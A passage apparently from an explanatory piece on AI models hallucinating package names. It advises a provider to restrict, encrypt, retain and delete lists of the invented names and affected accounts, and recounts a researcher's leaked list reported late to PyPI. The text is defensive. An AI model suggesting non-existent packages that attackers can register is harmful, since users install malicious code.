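Few people need all of these records. A registry and the engineers who retrain the model need only the names. The team that ranks the errors also needs the counts, but only the staff who send warnings need to know which accounts received a name. The provider should store these records separately, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and log who opens them. It should also keep them out of any repository from which staff publish code, because Churilov's list leaked that way.

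The provider can delete the list of affected accounts once it has warned them and finished investigating. It can delete the detailed counts after the registry has blocked the name and the corrected model has passed a new test. The names and discovery dates are worth keeping longer, because the provider has to watch for new registrations and may later want to show how early it found each error.

If the list leaks, the provider should assume that attackers have it and ask the registries to block every open name the same day. Deleting the file isn't enough because copies can survive, as one of Churilov's repository did. He told Socket about the leak in July but didn't tell PyPI Security until November 7, so PyPI, which held most of the names, had no reason to hurry for more than three months.
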